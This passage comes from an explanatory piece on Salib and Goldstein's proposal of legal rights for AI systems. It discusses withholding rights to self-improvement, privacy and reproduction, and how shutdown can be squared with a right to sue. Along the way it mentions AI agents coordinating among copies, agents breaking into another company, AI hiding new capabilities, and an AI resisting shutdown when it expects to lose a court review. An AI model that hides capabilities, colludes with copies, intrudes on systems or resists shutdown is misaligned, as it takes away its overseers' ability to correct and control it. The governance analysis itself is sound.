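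Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights that people take for granted. An AI system would have no right to improve itself, because a sudden jump in its abilities could upset the balance between AI systems and people. It would have no general right to privacy, which it could use to hide new capabilities. It would also have no right to reproduce, because software is so easy to copy that AI systems could soon outnumber people. Salib and Goldstein warn that the incentives they propose might stop working if an AI system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. Most of the agents that coordinated on OpenAI's message board were copies of one model.

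Shutdown is the hardest case, because the right to sue is supposed to protect AI systems from people who would destroy them. Few people would want OpenAI to need a judge's permission before stopping agents that were breaking into another company. The law could allow an emergency shutdown and have a court review it afterwards, as it does when the police arrest someone without a warrant. But an AI system that expected to lose the review would again have nothing to lose by resisting.
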